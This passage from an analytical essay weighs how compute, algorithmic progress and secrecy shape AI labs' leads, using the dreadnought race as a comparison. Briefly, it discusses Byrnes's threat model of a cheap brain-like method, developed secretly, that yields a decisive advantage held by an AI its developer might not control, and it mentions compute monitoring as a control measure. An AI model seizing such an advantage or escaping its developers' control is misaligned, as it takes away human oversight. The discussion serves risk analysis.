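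Both statements can be true, because researchers use chips to run many experiments to find out which techniques work, as well as to train released models. A rival that learned the techniques could train a strong model with far less compute than it took to discover them, but one that had to find them itself would also need chips for the experiments. The fourth premise is therefore fairly plausible for rivals that copy the techniques and much less plausible for those that do independent research. Secrecy is also more important to a leader than it would seem from chip counts alone.

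In the online forum thread *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) took Kaplan's figure as bad news for plans to control dangerous AI by monitoring large data centres, since smaller ones might soon be enough. Vladimir Nesov replied that Kaplan was describing most of the models released that year. Anthropic's largest models may well have used more, so the best systems could still need more compute than most rivals have.

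The second disclosure concerns OpenAI. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Until early 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. If these figures use natural logarithms, perplexity, a related measure of how uncertain a model is about what comes next, was falling by about 2% a year and is now falling by about 14%.

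In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) explains this acceleration without another change of method. In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years while its researchers continued to improve their techniques. Once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of improvements and a large stock of chips at the same time. gw offers this only as the default explanation, but it fits the timing. If it is right, the acceleration came from accumulated techniques and chips, and a rival with neither could not have matched it. The loss figures cannot settle the question, because OpenAI did not publish them alongside the compute used for each model.

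### How quickly rivals would learn

DeepSeek matched o1 four months after OpenAI previewed it, which suggests that a new method spreads fast. Getting the full benefit may take longer. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning, but that Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. One possible reason is that Anthropic took another year to use reinforcement learning on the same scale. If so, even a strong competitor that knew about the method needed much longer than four months to master it.

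In any case, a follower needs less compute than the leader did to reach the same capability. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) compares three estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls, which come to roughly a factor of three or four a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks only at capabilities that a leading model has already reached, and finds that the compute needed falls by a factor of 16 or 60 a year, depending on the method of averaging. Its author expects about 20, but the estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 2 to 200, and it relies heavily on a few models that had used unusually large amounts of compute for their results.

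Suppose the leader has ten times the rival's compute, and both spend everything on one model. If the compute needed to reach a given level falls by a factor of *g* each year, the rival reaches the leader's present level after log 10 / log *g* years. That is 25 months if *g* is 3, 9 months if it is 20 and 7 months if it is 60. The higher values of *g* give delays closer to the lag of seven or eight months between Chinese and American models, although distillation and differences in compute also affect that lag.

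Secrecy may lengthen the head start. Sutskever told Patel that he had ideas about how to make models learn as people do but could not discuss them freely. He expected that when a company released a new kind of system, competitors would learn that something different was possible but not how to build it. They would then work it out, as they had before. If the company released nothing, they would not have that first clue.

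### Byrnes and the method that needs almost no compute

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, describes a change in AI methods that would satisfy the argument's premises far better than past changes did. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that language models will never reach superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. He expects a different method, closer to how the brain learns, to reach it. His main evidence is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer. He thinks the cortex is largely one general learning system, its design has to be simple enough to fit in the genome, and nobody yet understands it.

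Byrnes guesses that a human-level system would need about one gaming graphics chip, even to train it from scratch. Tens of thousands of people or groups could then afford to build one. He expects that once the method did anything impressive, reaching superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of further research, and at most about two years of calendar time.

This amounts to an enormous rise in *b* in the formula for capability, so almost anyone with a computer could pass the level that matters. The leader's chips would no longer keep others out. The leader's text data would also lose much of its value, because Byrnes does not expect the new method to learn by imitating human writing.

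The brain shows that a much more efficient learner is possible, but it is weaker evidence that people will soon find one or that it would run on a single chip. Byrnes says his figure rests largely on his opinions about what the brain computes, and Sutskever mentioned to Patel that neurons might do more computation than people think. The record of gains that depend on scale also counts against a method that needs very little compute. Byrnes replied in July 2026 that language models have had a long series of improvements partly because they rely on data and compute, and that a brain-like method would not share this reliance. That is a fair reason not to extrapolate from language models, but it leaves little other evidence.

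His view that language models would remain ordinary research tools, like programming software, looks less convincing than it did in June 2025. If AI is responsible for even a third of the speed-up at Anthropic, a company that already has such systems is more likely to find the new method first, or to copy it within weeks.

### When a lead becomes decisive

A change of method could also give somebody what Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. Whether it does depends mainly on two lengths of time. Let *H* be the head start, the time before anyone else has a working version of the method. Let *T* be the time the first developer needs to turn its version into a system that could stop others from catching up. A decisive advantage is possible only if *T* is shorter than *H*. The table uses invented times:

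| Who finds the method | *H* | *T* | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present leader | 7 months | 2 years | It stays ahead, mainly because of its chips |
| Present leader | 2 years | 6 months | Its lead could become decisive |
| Small rival | 7 months | 2 years | It leads for a time, then larger companies overtake it |
| Small rival | 2 years | 6 months | The old lead disappears, and the rival's could become decisive |

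With the head starts seen so far, *T* would have to be a few months at most. Byrnes thinks it could be, and does not rule out a single training run that takes a system from apparently irrelevant to superintelligent. His scenario therefore removes the old leader's advantage and creates a much larger one almost at once, although tens of thousands of others could afford to build the same thing. Because it is cheap to build, *H* is short once people know how it works, but *T* may be shorter still. *T* would shrink further if AI systems went on to improve themselves.

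Very low costs would also make secrecy easier. A company that needs billions of dollars for its next model has to release products and impress investors. Byrnes points out that a team with a few chips would need little early revenue and might release nothing before it had superintelligence. Safe Superintelligence has considered a similar course for other reasons. Sutskever saw merit in working without market pressure, but had come to think that people should see powerful AI in stages.

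He also doubted that one company would end up with everything. In his experience, other companies scramble to copy an advance and then push prices down. He expected companies to specialise, because each would put so much compute and experience into its own kind of work that others would not want to repeat the effort. Patel replied that the first company with a system that learned like a person could set one copy to learn every job. Sutskever called this a valid argument but had a strong intuition that events would go differently. Sutskever's prediction seems right if *H* is a few months and learning a job takes years, while Patel's seems right if the learning is fast.

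In Byrnes's version, the AI itself would hold the advantage, and its developer might not be able to control it. A company could then win the race and still not get what it wanted, a danger that no navy faced with its own battleships. If a leader might lose decisively to a rival, waiting is riskier and the leader has more reason to move first, but only if it can safely use what it builds.

### Where the battleship comparison fails

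The most obvious difference between AI models and warships is that models are easy to copy. A yard took two years or more to build a second dreadnought, about as long as the first, while a developer can copy a finished model onto thousands of chips within hours. The developer can also replace all its old models at once, so it has less reason than a navy to worry about the value of its existing stock. Copying also means that a thief can take the whole model. Stolen drawings of the *Dreadnought* would have saved German designers time, but Germany would still have had to make the guns and armour.

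A navy needed shipyards to build its fleet and ships to fight, but an AI company uses chips for both jobs and can move them from training its next model to running its present one. Its building rate and its current strength therefore both depend on its chips, and it keeps much of both if a new method does not make those chips obsolete.

The change could also be larger. Under Lanchester's square law, one dreadnought was worth about 1.4 pre-dreadnoughts with half its broadside, and a navy with enough old ships could still fight. Old AI models might be no match for the kind of system Byrnes describes, however many copies their owner ran. Neither the transformer nor reasoning models brought a change close to that large.

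Finally, AI rivals can see much less of each other's work than navies could. A hull on a slipway was hard to hide, so if Britain had waited in 1905, it would have had a good chance of noticing a German dreadnought in time to reply. An AI company can test a new method on chips that look the same from outside whatever they are running, so a leader that waited, planning to copy, might learn of the method only when a rival released it.
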